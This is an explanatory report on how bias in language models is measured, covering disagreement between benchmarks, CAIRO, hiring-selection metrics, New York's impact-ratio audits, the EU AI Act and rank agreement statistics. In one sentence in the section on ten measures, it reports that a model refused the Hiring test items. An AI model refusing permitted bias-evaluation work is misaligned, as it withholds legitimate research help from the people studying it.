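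The choice of K can also reverse a ranking. With only the top completion, RoBERTa-large scored slightly worse than RoBERTa-base, at 2.62% against 2.38%. With the top 20, it scored much better, at 3.05% against 5.74%.

The word list has gaps and some questionable entries. For Italian, it includes "buffone" (clown) but not the feminine "buffona", so the test undercounts insults to women. It also counts words for homosexuality as hurtful, although Nozza and colleagues accept that a completion such as "he is gay" is not necessarily hurtful. A word list can miss an insult that contains no offensive word, so *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) added a toxicity classifier when it applied HONEST to Danish, Norwegian and Swedish.

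### Two scoring tools, two verdicts

Even with the same prompts, the choice of scoring tool can determine which group appears to be treated worse. Sentiment measures the tone of a whole text, while regard measures the attitude towards the person in it. For example, "She mourned her murdered brother" has a negative tone but does not present the woman unfavourably.

Dhamala and colleagues measured sentiment and regard in text from GPT-2, BERT, three settings of a model called CTRL, and Wikipedia. Overall, 6.9% of the texts about actors had negative sentiment, compared with 4.7% of those about actresses, which suggests a bias against men. But positive regard was more common for men in all six sources, which suggests the opposite bias. Negative regard was more common for women in GPT-2's text and for men in the other five sources. A tester who reported only one of these results could therefore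 conclude that most of the models were biased against men or that they were biased against women, depending on the result chosen.

The scoring tools make mistakes. When Dhamala and colleagues compared them with the judgements of crowd workers, the tools that detect whether a text is about a man or a woman did well, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but the correlations were only 0.52 for sentiment and 0.58 for toxicity. The toxicity classifier caught 67% of the texts that people considered toxic, in a sample of 152. Missed texts have little effect on a comparison between groups if the tool misses the same share for each group, but these results don't show whether it does.

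Toxic text was also very rare, with the classifier flagging less than 0.5% of the texts. The 639 religion prompts produced only a handful of toxic texts, all about Islam, Christianity or atheism. One more or one fewer could change which religion seemed to fare worst, so a toxicity gap on these prompts is unlikely to be reliable.

### Why the measures disagree about models

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, tested whether the three measures agree about which models are more biased. They used ten models that were already old, including GPT-2 and several sizes of OPT and Pythia, none with more than 6 billion parameters. So that differences in scoring would not affect the comparison, they replaced the original metrics with one based on toxicity:

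bias = average over prompts of Σ |T̄ − Tₛ|.

Tₛ is the toxicity of the model's text about group s, and T̄ is the average across groups. If the toxicity is 0.02 for Christians, 0.04 for Jews and 0.09 for Muslims, the average is 0.05 and the score is 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Across ten models, HolisticBias had a correlation of 0.30 with HONEST for gender and 0.18 with BOLD for religion. Both correlations are low, but ten models are too few to estimate them precisely. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.4 to 0.8 for gender and −0.5 to 0.7 for religion.

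Zayed and colleagues suggest six causes of the disagreement:

- **Sentence structure.** A model may respond differently to an active sentence and a passive one.
- **Word choice.** Earlier research found that a model can give different answers about "the capital of the U.S." and "the capital of America".
- **Source of the prompts.** Models may do better on text that resembles their training data. BERT, for example, might beat GPT-style models on facts drawn from a source it was trained on.
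- **Scoring.** When the team scored HONEST's outputs for toxicity instead of hurtful words, the models' gender scores changed.
- **Meaning of the prompts.** "The woman is known as a" invites an insult more than the start of an actor's biography does.
- **Subgroups.** BOLD compares actors with actresses, while HolisticBias also covers transgender and nonbinary people.

The evidence for these causes varies. The team used three language models to rephrase BOLD's religion prompts, and the scores changed substantially, which supports the points about wording and source. Their point about the meaning of the prompts is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The choice of subgroups clearly matters, since the correlations rose when the team restricted the measures to shared groups. It can matter even within one measure, as *FairBelief* (2024) found that HONEST scores for prompts about men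 and women differed in size from those for prompts about queer identities.

The causes also call for different responses. If a paraphrase changes the score, the measure is unreliable and the tester needs more prompts. If two measures cover different subgroups, both may be reliable, and their disagreement may show that a model treats actresses well and transgender people badly. Forcing the measures to agree would hide such a difference. The list omits chance, which may also explain a disagreement, particularly when toxic text is as rare as in the original BOLD results.

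### CAIRO: choosing prompts that make the measures agree

Zayed and colleagues propose a remedy called CAIRO (Correlated Fairness Output). ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral each paraphrase a measure's prompts five times, giving 15 versions. CAIRO combines the original prompts with different selections of these versions and scores all ten models with each combination. It then keeps the pair of combinations, one for each measure, whose scores correlate best. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.90 for gender and from 0.18 to 0.98 for religion.

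These figures are weak evidence that the measures now capture bias correctly, because CAIRO selected the prompts for producing high correlations. If a tester adds two of the 15 versions to each measure's original prompts, there are 105 possible prompt sets per measure and 105 × 105 = 11,025 pairs of sets. If the scores were pure noise and the pairs were independent, about two of those pairs would reach a correlation of 0.90 across ten models. The real pairs share many prompts, so chance is less likely to produce such a high correlation than this calculation implies. But the published p-values, 0.0009 for gender and 0.00006 for religion, don't account for the search.

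The team's own comparison strengthens the objection. Besides the best combination, they calculated the average correlation over all combinations of each size. Adding paraphrases raised the best correlation but did not raise the average by a similar amount. If the paraphrases had mainly cancelled out quirks of wording, a typical combination should have improved too.

CAIRO also changes which models look most biased. With the original religion prompts, BOLD and HolisticBias ranked different models as most biased, but with CAIRO both ranked OPT 1.3B first. Only two models are among the five most biased both before and after CAIRO is applied. The experiment does not show that the new ranking is more accurate, and Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that two measures can correlate and still measure the wrong thing.

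Zayed and colleagues chose the prompts and calculated the correlation using the same ten models. A fairer test would use different models for each step. Even a high correlation on new models would show only that the agreement was stable, so a tester would still need to compare the scores with something independent, such as people's judgements of the text.

CAIRO failed to produce a high correlation between HolisticBias and BOLD for gender or race. Zayed and colleagues attribute this to the lack of overlap between the subgroups the two cover. For race, BOLD covers four American groups, while HolisticBias also includes Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and others. Zayed and colleagues expect similar failures when the prompts differ greatly in meaning, and smaller gains when the paraphrasing models share much of their training data. The failure counts slightly in CAIRO's favour, because it shows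 that the search cannot make just any two measures agree.

Paraphrasing prompts is still useful without selecting them by score. A tester can write several versions of each prompt, fix the set before seeing any scores, and report how much the results vary between versions.

### Short tests and realistic writing tasks

BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST use prompts that few people would type into a chatbot. Lum and colleagues studied whether short, artificial tests can predict bias in longer writing that people might request. The first version of their study, from 2024, used three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM.

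They adapted three short tests of gender and occupation. In one, they gave the model a WinoBias sentence, asked whom the pronoun referred to, and scored the answers with the stereotype formula described earlier. In the other two, they gave the model an unfinished phrase such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words, using the neutrality and skew formulas.

The team then asked the models for three kinds of text about people in the same 40 occupations:

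- **Bedtime stories** about a child who grows up to do the job, which might influence what children think they can become.
- **User personas**, the short sketches of imaginary customers that designers use, which might affect whose needs a product serves.
- **Language exercises** for people learning English, which might teach them to link a job with "he" or "she".

A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were masculine. The same three formulas then gave nine realistic scores for each model.

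All three short tests picked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the least biased of the three sizes, but it was the least biased on only two of the nine realistic scores. A random pick would match three on average. In the version published in 2025, which scored the "accountant is" prompt with all three formulas, the short test's choice matched three of the nine. When Lum and colleagues chose from all seven models instead, the short test's choice matched none, though a random pick would also match none about a quarter of the time if the nine results were independent.

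The 2025 version also reports how well the short test's ranking of the seven models matched the ranking from each realistic task:

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average of these rank correlations is 0.12. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. This result gives a buyer no reason to trust the short test, but it does not show that the test is useless. Lum and colleagues similarly conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for bias in real use.

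Results on the realistic tasks also correlated weakly with one another. Averaged over the three formulas, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. Making a test more realistic therefore does not make its results generalize to other tasks. A publisher who wants to generate children's stories should test the model on stories, and the results may be of little use for predicting how the same model writes personas.

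Lum and colleagues checked other explanations for the low correlation between the short and realistic tests. With the Llama 2 models, they tried ten versions of the short prompt and ten of each realistic one. The scores varied more between versions of the short prompt than between versions of a realistic one, and the correlation was still low. They also compared results for individual occupations, in case the averages hid a relationship, and found none. A manual check suggested that the models had not repeated nearly identical texts.

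For skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues treated the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that reversed every stereotype would get the best stereotype score. Ranking models by distance from zero instead could change which model ranks best on six of the nine realistic scores.

The study has other limits. It covers only men and women, and only a few models, all now old. Lum and colleagues chose the tasks from media reports and wrote the prompts themselves, so these may not resemble what parents, designers and teachers type. They also did not measure how the texts affected readers. They recommend building future tests from real conversations, such as those in the WildChat collection.

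### Newer models and other kinds of prompts

Later studies support parts of these findings, though none repeats either experiment exactly. *MIRAGE* (2026) measured anti-Muslim bias in six models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared scores prompt by prompt. Scores from direct text completion had a rank correlation of 0.61 with scores from step-by-step reasoning, but only 0.34 with scores from agent tasks. About 38% of the agent tasks in which Muslims fared clearly worse than the comparison group came from prompts that rarely led to violent text in direct completion, so a tester who used completion to find risky situations would have missed many of them. These correlations compare prompts within a model, so they do not show whether the conditions would rank the models differently.

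Models may also respond to signs that a prompt is a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts resembling a familiar gender-bias test led to fewer uses of "he" and more of "they" than less suggestive prompts did. A good score could therefore come from the prompt's format and not carry over to ordinary requests. Metrics that count discrete choices tended to magnify the effect of the prompt, while metrics based on word probabilities were more stable and conservative.

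Compressing a model can improve one measure while worsening another. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. They tested models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using BOLD prompts to measure toxicity and sentiment. Quantization tended to lower toxicity and had little effect on sentiment, but it slightly increased stereotyping and unfairness in generated answers. A developer who checked only toxicity would have concluded that quantization was harmless or even beneficial.

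The most aggressive compression of Llama 3.1 8B improved its score on one test of stereotyping and worsened it on another. On RedditBias, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, the score improved from 73.4 to 66.7, where 50 is ideal. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the bias score worsened from 3.8 to 13.0, where 0 is ideal. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from 63% to 43%, so part of the improvement on RedditBias may reflect a weaker ability to tell sentences apart rather than less bias.

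Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried BOLD and HolisticBias for *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* but chose BBQ because sentence completion does not show the steps of a model's reasoning. In the five models they tested, the correlation between bias in the written reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Testers therefore have to decide whether to score the reasoning, the final text or both when a model reasons before it writes.

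Others have kept open-ended writing but changed the prompts. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) uses stories set in 87 kinds of location, arguing that multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank tests find only the associations a tester has thought of in advance. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) makes a similar case for having models invent characters. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defends short tests and made models choose between two options in brief templates, but its authors acknowledge that this method tests associations more than harm in real use.

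Free writing is harder to score. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) points out that existing open-ended tests do not reliably distinguish a model that expresses a stereotype from one that merely acknowledges it, for instance by writing "Society typically associates". The paper offers a set of realistic, human-checked questions. Because a program generated them to provoke bias, the results can show how a model might fail but not how often ordinary users would encounter the failure.

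## From scores to decisions: bias measures in hiring

Even a test built on realistic requests can miss harm if it measures only scores and not the decisions based on them. When an employer interviews only the top-scoring applicants, a metric calculated from everyone's scores can show no bias even though one group gets every interview.

### Equal averages, unequal places

Suppose a model gives four applicants from group A scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2, and four from group B scores of 5, 5, 5 and 5. Both groups average 5, so the mean gap is zero. But if the employer hires the three highest scorers, all three come from group A. The score of 2 lowers A's average to match B's but doesn't affect who is hired.

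The rank-biserial correlation uses only the order of the scores. The tester takes every possible pair of applicants with one from each group. If f is the share of pairs in which A's applicant scores higher, and u is the share in which B's does, then

rank-biserial correlation = f − u.

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. In this example, A's three 6s are higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and its 2 is lower in the other four, so the correlation is 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.5, which correctly shows an advantage for A.

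This metric can also fail, because the correlation covers the whole ranking while the employer cuts it at one point. Suppose A's scores are 9, 5 and 1, B's are 5, 5 and 5, and there is one place. A's 9 is higher than all three of B's scores, the 5 ties with them and the 1 is lower, so the correlation is zero. The mean gap is also zero, yet A gets the place. With five places, the advantage would reverse, since only A's lowest scorer would miss out.

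A tester who knows the number of places can avoid the problem by simulating the selection and comparing the share of each group that is selected. A metric that predicts the result is more useful when the number of places is unknown or keeps changing.

### Selecting from CVs and essays

*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Hannah Cyberey, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025) tests how well four metrics predict such results. It uses ten open models, all now old, ranging from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to Llama 3 (70 billion).

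For the first task, the models judged whether a candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs, and the probability of "Yes" was the score. The CVs had names typical of men and women from four racial groups. Each simulated round included one candidate from each of the eight groups, and the highest scorers were selected. For the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by students from ten Asian countries, and the highest-graded essays won.

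Besides the mean gap and the rank-biserial correlation, the team tested two metrics that compare whole distributions of scores. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions overlap. Earth mover's distance measures how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. In the first example above, three of A's scores would move by 1 and the fourth by 3, so the distance is 6/4 = 1.5. Neither metric shows which group is ahead. If A's scores were 4, 4, 4 and 8, both metrics would stay the same, but B would get two of the three places.

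The table shows each metric's correlation with the gap in selection rates (demographic parity) and with the same gap among qualified candidates only (equal opportunity):

| Metric | CVs, all | CVs, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
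| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

On CVs, the mean gap was almost useless for predicting the gap in selection rates. The correlation between the two stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of places rose from one to five. On essays, the mean gap predicted the gap in selection rates nearly as well as the rank-biserial correlation did.

Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the scores may explain the difference between tasks. The essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while the CV scores were strongly skewed, with a long tail of low scores and more extreme values. As in the first example, very low scores can change a group's average without changing who is selected. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The CV groups differed in the names, whereas the essay groups consisted of different writers with different levels of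 English. Larger differences between groups are easier for any metric to detect.

The failure on CVs also affected the choice of model. When the team ranked the ten models by bias, with two places per round, the common metrics often ranked more biased models as fairer. They also understated white women's disadvantage relative to white men. An auditor using these metrics could therefore have chosen a more biased model and overlooked that disadvantage. The ranking by rank-biserial correlation was much closer to the ranking by actual selection gaps. Agreement between the two averaged at least 0.95 on both tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and the top positions count most.

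The rank-biserial correlation had a built-in advantage, because the simulated employer also selected people by the order of their scores. Recruiters who read the shortlist and overrule the model could produce different gaps. The result is still useful to anyone auditing a tool that selects from the top of a ranking.

### An applicant ranking that passed almost every test

Employers often use applicant tracking systems to sort applications. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) applied nine metrics to one method of ranking applicants. The method turns each CV and job description into an embedding and ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between the two. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

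Language models wrote the CVs for 100 candidates for each of five jobs. Each CV had a neutral version and nine altered ones, which combined signs of gender, North African origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. The instructions were to keep the qualifications the same. The team then measured what changed between the neutral version and each altered one, using a shortlist of ten for the first five metrics below and of fifteen for the rest:

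| Metric | Altered versions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | 0.001 to 0.007 | at most 0.02 |
| Average change in rank | 4.3 to 5.3 places | at most 5 |
| Candidates who entered or left the shortlist | 1.6% to 3.2% | at most 5% |
| Shortlisted candidates who kept their place | 84% to 92% | at least 80% |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 to 0.92 | at least 0.80 |
| Qualified candidates who made the shortlist | 82% to 88% | at least 80% |
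| Ranking quality | 0.78 to 0.84 | at least 0.80 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 to 0.04 | at most 0.10 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 to 0.04 | at most 0.10 |

The nine metrics and ten versions gave 90 results, of which 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. One of the four came from the change in rank and three came from ranking quality, which measures how near the top the qualified candidates appear. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that an audit needs several kinds of metric, since an audit using only the other metrics would have found nothing to investigate.

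The change in rank shows effects that are easy to miss in the scores. Scores shifted by less than 0.01 on average, but candidates moved by four or five places on average, enough to put someone who was eighth outside a shortlist of ten. The version that exceeded the limit described an older disabled woman. This doesn't show that the system disadvantaged her, because the metric counts movement in either direction and her version also had the largest average increase in score. Some of the movement may also come from the rewriting itself, which the study couldn't isolate because it had no versions that reworded the CV without adding signs of identity.

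The three flags for ranking quality are weak evidence of bias, because the ranker's ordinary performance was near the pass mark. One flag was for the neutral CVs, which scored 0.786. The two altered versions scored slightly above and slightly below that, at 0.793 and 0.780.

The passes need the same scrutiny. A 3.2% change in shortlist membership means 16 changes among 500 candidates, with eight people entering the shortlists and eight leaving. But the five shortlists had only 50 places in total, so 16% of the people on them lost their place. The 3.2% is small because it is a share of all 500 candidates, most of whom were never close to being shortlisted. The impact ratio adds no information here, because it divides the share who kept their place by the neutral version's share, which is 100% by definition. Seven of the 86 passes come from comparing the neutral version with itself.

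A more serious problem is that candidates competed only against others with the same alteration. Suppose the system took 0.1 off the score of everyone who mentioned a disability. The candidates in that version would stay in the same order, so only the average change in score would reveal the penalty. In a real competition, they would rank lower against candidates who didn't mention one. A more realistic test would rank each altered CV among the unaltered ones.

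Yashwant and colleagues present the study as a worked example rather than an assessment of a deployed system. They ran it once and used a fixed rule, rather than recruiters' judgments, to determine which candidates counted as qualified. The study is better evidence about how metrics behave than about discrimination in hiring software.

### New York City's prescribed ratio

Lawmakers can choose the metric for the tester. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a bias audit, in which an independent auditor must test a hiring tool for disparate impact, a disproportionate effect on a group whether or not anyone intended it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers may not use a covered tool unless it has been audited within the past year and they have published a summary of the results.

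DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the formula:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

The impact ratio is demographic parity written as a ratio. If an employer selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.67. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

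The calculation follows US federal guidelines on employee selection, which also contain the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. New York's rule requires the ratio but sets no minimum. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though employers must still obey other laws against discrimination.

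A fixed formula makes audits easier to compare and stops a company from choosing the metric that makes its tool look best. When a tool selects people, the formula also measures the decision directly because it uses selection rates.

When a tool only scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This works for both examples at the start of the section, where some of A's applicants score above the median and none of B's do. But suppose A's scores are 9, 8, 2 and 1, and B's are 7, 6, 4 and 3. The median is 5, and half of each group is above it, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. The mean gap and the rank-biserial correlation are both zero. Yet if the employer interviews the two highest scorers, both come from group A. The median is a poor substitute for the employer's cut-off when few applicants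 are selected.

Small groups make the ratio unstable. In one of DCWP's worked examples, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, a 75% rate that tied with Hispanic men for the highest of any group. If the fourth man had also scored above the median and the other rates had stayed the same, every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter, and Hispanic men's would have gone from 1.00 to 0.75.

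An auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which helps with this problem but can hide a low ratio. In another of the department's examples, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could leave out their ratio. The summary would still have to give their number and selection rate and justify the exclusion. One more selection among the 17 would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

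A related weakness of the four-fifths rule is that it ignores sample size. If an employer selects 4 of 100 men and 3 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.80 threshold because of one person. If it selects 600 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.80 and meets the threshold, although chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 120 people. DCWP does not require statistical significance, so readers have to look at the published numbers of applicants as well as the ratios.

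Auditors may also combine data from several employers, even if they hire for different jobs. The combined figure can hide bias at every one of them, as two invented employers show:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.57 |
| Employer 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Combined | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 1.00 |

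Both employers select women at little more than half the rate of men. The combined ratio is perfect because most of the women applied to the employer that selects more people.

The impact ratio doesn't account for qualifications. The hypothetical system described earlier selected 50% of one group and 20% of another, so its impact ratio would be 0.40, even though qualified people in both groups had the same chance of being selected. The required audit also doesn't cover age, disability, or software that searches for potential candidates before they apply.

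The calculation also excludes people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor must report how many there are but may not use software to guess their group. The ban avoids errors from guessing, but the ratio will be misleading if people who withhold this information fare differently from those who give it.

### The European Union's duty without a formula

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk and places duties on the companies that provide them, without prescribing a bias metric.

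The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the Act's data requirements, as amended in July 2026. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This could happen if a developer retrained a hiring tool on the careers of people the tool had helped select. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must suit the people and the setting for which the provider intends the system. A provider that tests a tool only on graduates, for instance, would have difficulty justifying its use for warehouse jobs.

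The article does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable or how to calculate it. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page, on technical documentation, requires providers to record the metrics they used for "potentially discriminatory impacts". Providers can therefore choose their metrics, but the authorities can examine that choice. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for public bodies that enforce equality law, lists ambiguous thresholds and the fit between fairness metrics and the law as open challenges.

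These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include AI used in employment.

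The same regulation makes testing easier in one respect. A company can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive personal data such as ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The new regulation extends this permission to the organisations that deploy those systems, so an employer could, where strictly necessary, use the data to check its own selections rather than relying only on the provider's tests.

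Because providers can choose the metric, the provider of the hypothetical system with an impact ratio of 0.40 could instead report its equal opportunity gap, which is zero. The documentation would disclose which metric the provider had used, but an authority would still have to ask for the impact ratio.

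## Testing whether measures agree

An equal opportunity gap and an impact ratio clearly measure different things, but most pairs of bias measures are harder to judge. To find out whether two measures are similar or complementary, a tester has to apply both to the same models, put the scores on a common scale and check that each measure is reliable. These steps have to come before testing whether the two measures' rankings of the models agree more than expected by chance.

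Choosing a common scale takes some thought because a WinoBias gap is best at 0, a GAP ratio at 1 and BBQ accuracy at 100%. Ranking the models removes the units, but the tester still has to decide whether "more biased" means leaning further towards men or scoring further from zero in either direction.

### Kendall's *W* and its chance baseline

To calculate Kendall's *W*, the tester ranks the models under each measure and adds up each model's ranks. If the measures agree, some models get high totals and others low ones. If they don't, the totals bunch around the average. The formula is

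W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where m is the number of measures, n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Identical rankings give 1, and equal totals give 0. Here are three invented measures:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Measure 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Measure 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
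| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, and W = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 0.78.

Three measures that ranked four models at random would still reach that value about 5% of the time. The average *W* for random rankings by m measures is 1/m, which is 0.33 for three measures and about 0.12 for eight, so the same *W* can mean different things in studies with different numbers of measures. A permutation test estimates the *W* values expected by chance by shuffling each measure's ranks thousands of times and recalculating *W* after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a *W* at least as high as the observed one.

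Some researchers use fixed cut-offs instead. *Benchmark^2* (2026) averages Kendall's tau between one benchmark and the others in its field, and labels the average high if it is above 0.7, moderate if it is from 0.4 to 0.7, and low if it is below 0.4. These labels can mislead if the measures are unreliable.

### How unreliability limits agreement

Suppose that each model's score is a true value plus noise from the choice of test items. Reliability is then the share of the variation between models that comes from true differences. Noise in one measure is unrelated to noise in the other, so it dilutes the correlation:

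expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

If two measures capture exactly the same thing, their true correlation is 1. But if their reliabilities are 0.39 and 0.57, a tester can expect to observe a correlation of only √(0.39 × 0.57) = 0.47. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.31, which is low by the standard in *Benchmark^2*. A study of nine models would probably find no statistically significant correlation, because the observed value would have to reach 0.67, which would happen about one time in four.

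A tester can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from an observed one. An observed correlation of 0.40 between these measures would imply a true correlation of 0.40 / 0.47 = 0.85, so they would largely overlap. The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimates are, and those are often poor.

A measure can detect bias convincingly and still be too unreliable to rank models. The Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, has the same problem. According to *Reliability and statistical power*, the mismatch slows people down so consistently that even a small study can show it, but testing the same people twice often gives different rankings. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) traces this to how little individuals differ. An effect is easiest to detect when everyone shows it to the same degree, but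 then there is little difference between people to rank them by.

The arithmetic carries over to models. Leaving aside changes between testing sessions, reliability is

variance between models / (variance between models + error variance).

Suppose ten models each favour men by about 20 percentage points. Their true biases have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Every model is plainly biased, but the test's reliability is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so its ranking of them is mostly chance.

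### Ten measures on ten models

Guey and colleagues checked reliability and agreement together for occupational gender bias. They rebuilt ten measures in one program, with 268 items in all and between 12 and 40 for each measure. Eight of the measures gave a usable signed score, on which plus means favouring men or following stereotypes and minus means favouring women:

| Measure | What the model does | Average size | Average direction | Reliability |
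|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes imaginary people | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Resolves a pronoun | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 | none |
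| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | none |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes/no decisions about people | 0.04 | 0.00 | none |

The size column ignores each model's sign before averaging, and the direction column keeps it. "None" marks a negative estimate, meaning the models tended to rank in opposite orders on two halves of the items.

Guey and colleagues count all eight measures as detecting bias, because the confidence interval for the average size stays above zero. This is weak evidence, because random variation would push the average size above zero even for unbiased models, as it does with the neutrality score. The evidence is strong for the first five measures, whose direction stayed the same in at least 95% of random resamples of the items. The direction stayed the same in 52% of resamples for Reference Letters and 51% for Discrim-Eval, about what chance would produce. BOLD's direction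 was fairly stable, but the bias was tiny.

The rankings did not agree. *W* was 0.07 (p = 0.83), slightly below the average for random rankings and well below the 0.23 needed for significance. This calculation covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused the Hiring items.

How surprising is that? The reliabilities in the table allow a rough check. Suppose that all eight measures captured exactly the same thing and that the three marked "none" contributed only noise. The average correlation between pairs would be about 0.10. *W* and the average rank correlation ρ are linked by

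W = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m,

so *W* would be about 0.21, still under the threshold. The test was likely to miss even perfect underlying agreement. Guey and colleagues accept that their result follows from the low reliabilities and that they can rule out only strong agreement.

The results are also uncertain because the team rebuilt the measures instead of running the original code, and replaced the classifiers in BOLD and Reference Letters with word lists. Their version of BOLD has at most 40 items, a tiny fraction of the original, so its lack of reliability may not apply to the full dataset. The team also invented BiasLab and Hiring. Dropping BiasLab leaves *W* at 0.08, but Hiring is one of the two most reliable measures, and nobody else has tested it.

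### Saturation

The ranking excludes BBQ and BiasAsker because they were saturated. On BBQ, all ten models scored between −0.01 and 0.01 because they nearly always answered "unknown". BiasAsker asks models to compare groups directly, and the typical model answered "equal" 98% of the time. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, at 45%.

Gemini alone gave BiasAsker a reliability of 0.39, the same as that of Marked Personas. Any half of the items would put Gemini at one end of the ranking, so the two halves seem to agree even though they can't separate the other nine models. A tester who finds a respectable reliability should therefore recalculate it without the most extreme model.

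Saturation depends on the models and the subject as well as the measure. When Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, the share of the variance in BBQ scores that came from differences between models rose from 0.5% to 10.8%. BBQ separated the original models well on age but not at all on social class.

It is best to fix a rule for excluding saturated measures before looking at the rankings. Guey and colleagues mostly used a standard deviation below 0.02 as the criterion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead excluded a benchmark if the normalised gap between the top and median models was below 0.05, though both cutoffs are conventions.

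Models with saturated scores may still have a preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* tested ten open models on BBQ's ambiguous gender questions without the "unknown" option. The models chose the stereotyped answer more often than the anti-stereotyped one, by 6 to 34 percentage points. Removing the "unknown" option can make BBQ useful for ranking again, but it changes what the test measures. A company whose product lets the model answer "unknown" may care more about the original version.

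### A control with weaker models

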